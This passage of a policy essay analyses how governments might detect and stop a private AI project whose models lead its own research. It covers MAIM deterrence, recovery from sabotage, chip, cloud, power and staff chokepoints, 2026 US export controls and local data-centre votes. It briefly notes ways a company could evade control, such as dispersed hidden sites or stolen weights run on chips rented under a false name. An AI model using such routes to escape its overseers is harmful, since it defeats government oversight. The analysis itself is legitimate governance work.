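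A private project creates another difficulty, because MAIM is a threat by one government against another, and a government can't be deterred from allowing something it doesn't know about. Suppose Chinese spies found that an American company had handed its research over to its AI models without Washington knowing. If Beijing then threatened Washington, the threat would alert American officials, perhaps before any employee spoke up. They might suspect a trick, as Beria did, but they could send somebody to the company to check.

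### Knowing when to strike

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI research changes in small steps, with no equivalent of a missile launch, which is sudden, visible and unmistakable. If the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose by a few percentage points each quarter, no quarter would be the obvious time to risk a war.

A state might also miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was doing nothing unusual, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). An article from West Point's Modern War Institute expresses similar doubt that great powers could recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

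Inspections would help, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the argument for how to get them is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of an attack would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. But if the state can't tell without inspections whether its rival has crossed the red line, the rival has little reason to fear the threat.

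Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that vague red lines can still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. But a country knows at once when its power grid goes down, and there is no such obvious sign when a company's models take over its research, which weakens the comparison.

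A foreign government might also need more evidence before acting than the company's own government would. In the earlier example of employees' reports, the first report raised the probability to 17 per cent, which could justify an inspection at home. A foreign government that thought a needless war would be as bad as a missed breakthrough should not attack until the probability passed 50 per cent, so it would need two independent sources inside the company.

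It might also decide that the danger isn't worth a war. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with AGI still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear power. Nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender can hide, move and disguise its weapons. If leaders accept this, MAIM is less necessary and less credible. Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for a government facing one of its own companies, which it can't realistically threaten with nuclear weapons.

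### What an attack would leave behind

Developers save copies of a model while they train it. If saboteurs corrupt a training run on its fiftieth day and the staff notice on the sixtieth, the company can go back to the copy from day 49, losing about 11 days plus the time needed to find out what went wrong. MIRI adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice the sabotage quickly.

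Attacks on hardware also tend to be incomplete. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A company can move its work to another data centre or build a new one. The first chips at Colossus 2 were running within eight months. Model weights copied to a safe place would survive the attack.

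MIRI's essay describes war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects but didn't stop either. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz asks what a few months of delay would be worth.

A delay of a few months could give a government that is already responding enough time to act. In the fast case, officials are four months late, so an attack that delayed the project by five months would let them finish with a month to spare. Sabotage by a foreign rival could therefore help the company's own government, although officials busy with a foreign attack might not want to restrain its victim.

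Another objection is that a rival state may as well carry on, since it loses its project whether it gives it up or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research. They think the threat of attack might also push it towards less dangerous methods.

RAND analyst Michael Mazarr rejects the whole approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a standing threat to try would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and hide, disperse and duplicate parts of their own to make them harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting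 Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over slowing AI down.

Hidden sites and several copies of everything would make a project harder for a foreign enemy to destroy, but also harder for its own government to shut down. Officials who helped a company disperse its computers would therefore want to keep a list of every location.

MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These are easier to see than a change in who does the research, and a government can often control them without attacking anybody.

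### Why a few suppliers matter

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, though Google and others design their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the leading designs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two of them South Korean, supply almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

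Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, concludes that governments could work through this handful of companies to enforce limits on how much computing power anyone uses to train or run AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Even a country with no frontier AI developer could have some influence. The Dutch government already decides which of ASML's machines may go to China.

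Chips are only one of the things a project needs. The table gives rough estimates of how soon losing each one would affect a company.

| Resource | Who could withhold it | When the company would feel it | Effect on a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chipmakers, or the governments that license their exports | After about three months, once it has installed the chips already delivered | None |
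| Cloud service | The cloud company | Within hours or days | It stops until the company starts a copy elsewhere |
| Electricity | The utility | At once, or after a day or two if the site has backup generators | The same |
| Capital | Investors and lenders | When its cash runs low, often after a year or more | None until it can't pay for power |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves, or officials who issue visas | Within days if most leave together, or over years if fewer arrive | Little, because a small team can run it |

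Cutting off cloud service is the fastest of these controls that a government could use quietly, because one phone call to the provider might be enough. But it only works on companies that rent their computing power. Anthropic relies heavily on other companies' data centres, while Google owns its own and designs many of the chips in them.

A site with its own gas turbines, such as Colossus 2, could keep running after officials cut its grid connection, so they would have to stop its gas supply instead. A power cut is also public, so the company would go to court the same day.

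Financial pressure takes longer to affect a rich company than one without revenue, like Safe Superintelligence. Officials could warn investors that the government might seize or close a project, which would make it hard for the company to raise more money. The warning could backfire if the company decided to finish the project before its cash ran out.

Staff have already shown that they can stop a laboratory by threatening to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft. The board reinstated him. But the employees were defending their chief executive, and so many are much less likely to walk out at a government's request. The threat will also become less effective as models take over more of their work.

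### Stopping the next model and stopping this one

Suppose a company has 300,000 H100 chips. It owns 30,000 and rents the rest from a cloud provider. It has a finished model that is good at AI research and wants to train a successor with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes

10^27 ÷ (300,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 96 days

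where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Now the government persuades the cloud provider to withdraw its chips. With the 30,000 that remain, the same training would take 964 days, more than two and a half years.

The later the provider makes the cut, the less time the company needs to finish afterward. If the cut comes 80 days into training, the company needs only about 165 more days.

The company can also wait for better methods. Stix and colleagues considered threefold and ninefold yearly gains in efficiency, and at either rate the company does best to postpone the training until the training needs less computing power.

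| Yearly gain in efficiency | Best time to wait | Training time | Delay the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 964 days | 868 days |
| 3 times | 354 days | 332 days | 590 days |
| 9 times | 292 days | 166 days | 362 days |

The last column compares the finishing date with the original 96 days. Withdrawing nine-tenths of the chips delays completion by between one year and almost two and a half years. This delay is useful, but better software can cut it by more than half.

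The finished model is barely affected. If eight chips can run one copy, the company's own 30,000 can run 3,750 copies day and night. Even if each copy worked only as fast as a person, together they would do as much work as nearly 16,000 people working 40 hours a week, far more people than any AI laboratory employs. A manager who took the weights and rented 800 chips from another provider under a false name could run 100 copies.

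The copies would still be short of chips for experiments, because a chip that is running a copy cannot also test a new idea. This shortage is the most likely limit on research done by AI, so a government could slow that research a lot by withholding chips, even while the model keeps running. If the government is worried about what the model can already do, such as break into the state's own computers, it has to find and control every copy of the weights.

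### Chip export controls in 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 it has both loosened and tightened its policy. In January, the Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS now decides case by case whether to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips, where it previously presumed that it would refuse.

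In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that the guidance doesn't require data centres that received chips without a valid licence to stop using them, at least until BIS says otherwise.

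The export controls also had a gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have ended up in China, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

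On 16 November, just over four years after the first controls, BIS issued a 132-page rule meant to close this gap. Companies that sell chips or run data centres must now check who owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence. The Export Control Reform Act allowed BIS to issue the rule without first asking for public comments.

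BIS says the rule will stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in third countries to get round the existing limits, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). It is too early to know whether the rule will work. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, notes that Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards. This discretion lets officials react quickly to a new front company, but it also gives buyers a reason to lobby Lutnick.

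The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Chip controls are best suited to this part of the problem. They don't stop anyone from running a model that already exists, and they are weaker against a country that can make its own chips. At the efficiency assumed above, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, could train the successor model in about a year.

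Export controls do even less to restrain an American company with data centres in Texas, because its chips never leave the country. To ration chips at home, the US government would need a different legal power, such as the Defense Production Act. The controls show that a few officials can redirect a large part of the world's chip supply within months, and that buyers can spend years finding ways around the restrictions.

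### The November votes on data centres

American voters have also restricted AI companies' supply of computing power, for their own reasons. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to limit data centre construction, and only one town sided with the developers, according to reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

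*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among the voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills, water use and pollution. These objections don't depend on whether the chips are training a superintelligence or storing photographs, so the votes were not about AGI. A company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power and using less water.

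The votes will do little to stop a project that is already well advanced. They restrict new construction but leave existing data centres running, and a company rejected by one county can try another. A statewide limit would be harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Incoming senator James Talarico wants to end a data-centre sales-tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion.

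A shortage of data centre sites could make a private project harder to notice. If companies couldn't build, they would have more reason to seek progress through better software, which neighbours wouldn't see or hear. But states and towns now have leverage, because companies badly want permission to build. A state could grant a building permit on the condition that the company regularly reports what it uses the data centre for.

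### When the government needs the company

A government that cuts off an AI company may disrupt services it relies on itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud services for the Pentagon as well as developing AI or renting computers to those who do. A government could order a cloud company to stop serving one laboratory without disrupting the rest of the company's business. Stopping Google's own AI work would be harder, because Google would have to withhold its chips and data centres from its own researchers. Officials could order this, but Google's engineers would know better than officials whether the company had complied.

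The government could threaten to cancel a company's contracts, but the threat is only credible if another supplier can do the work. In June 2025 President Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk and suggested cancelling the government's contracts with his companies. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, the laboratory that trains Grok, so officials who wanted to put pressure on the laboratory would now have to put pressure on a company that also launches the government's satellites.
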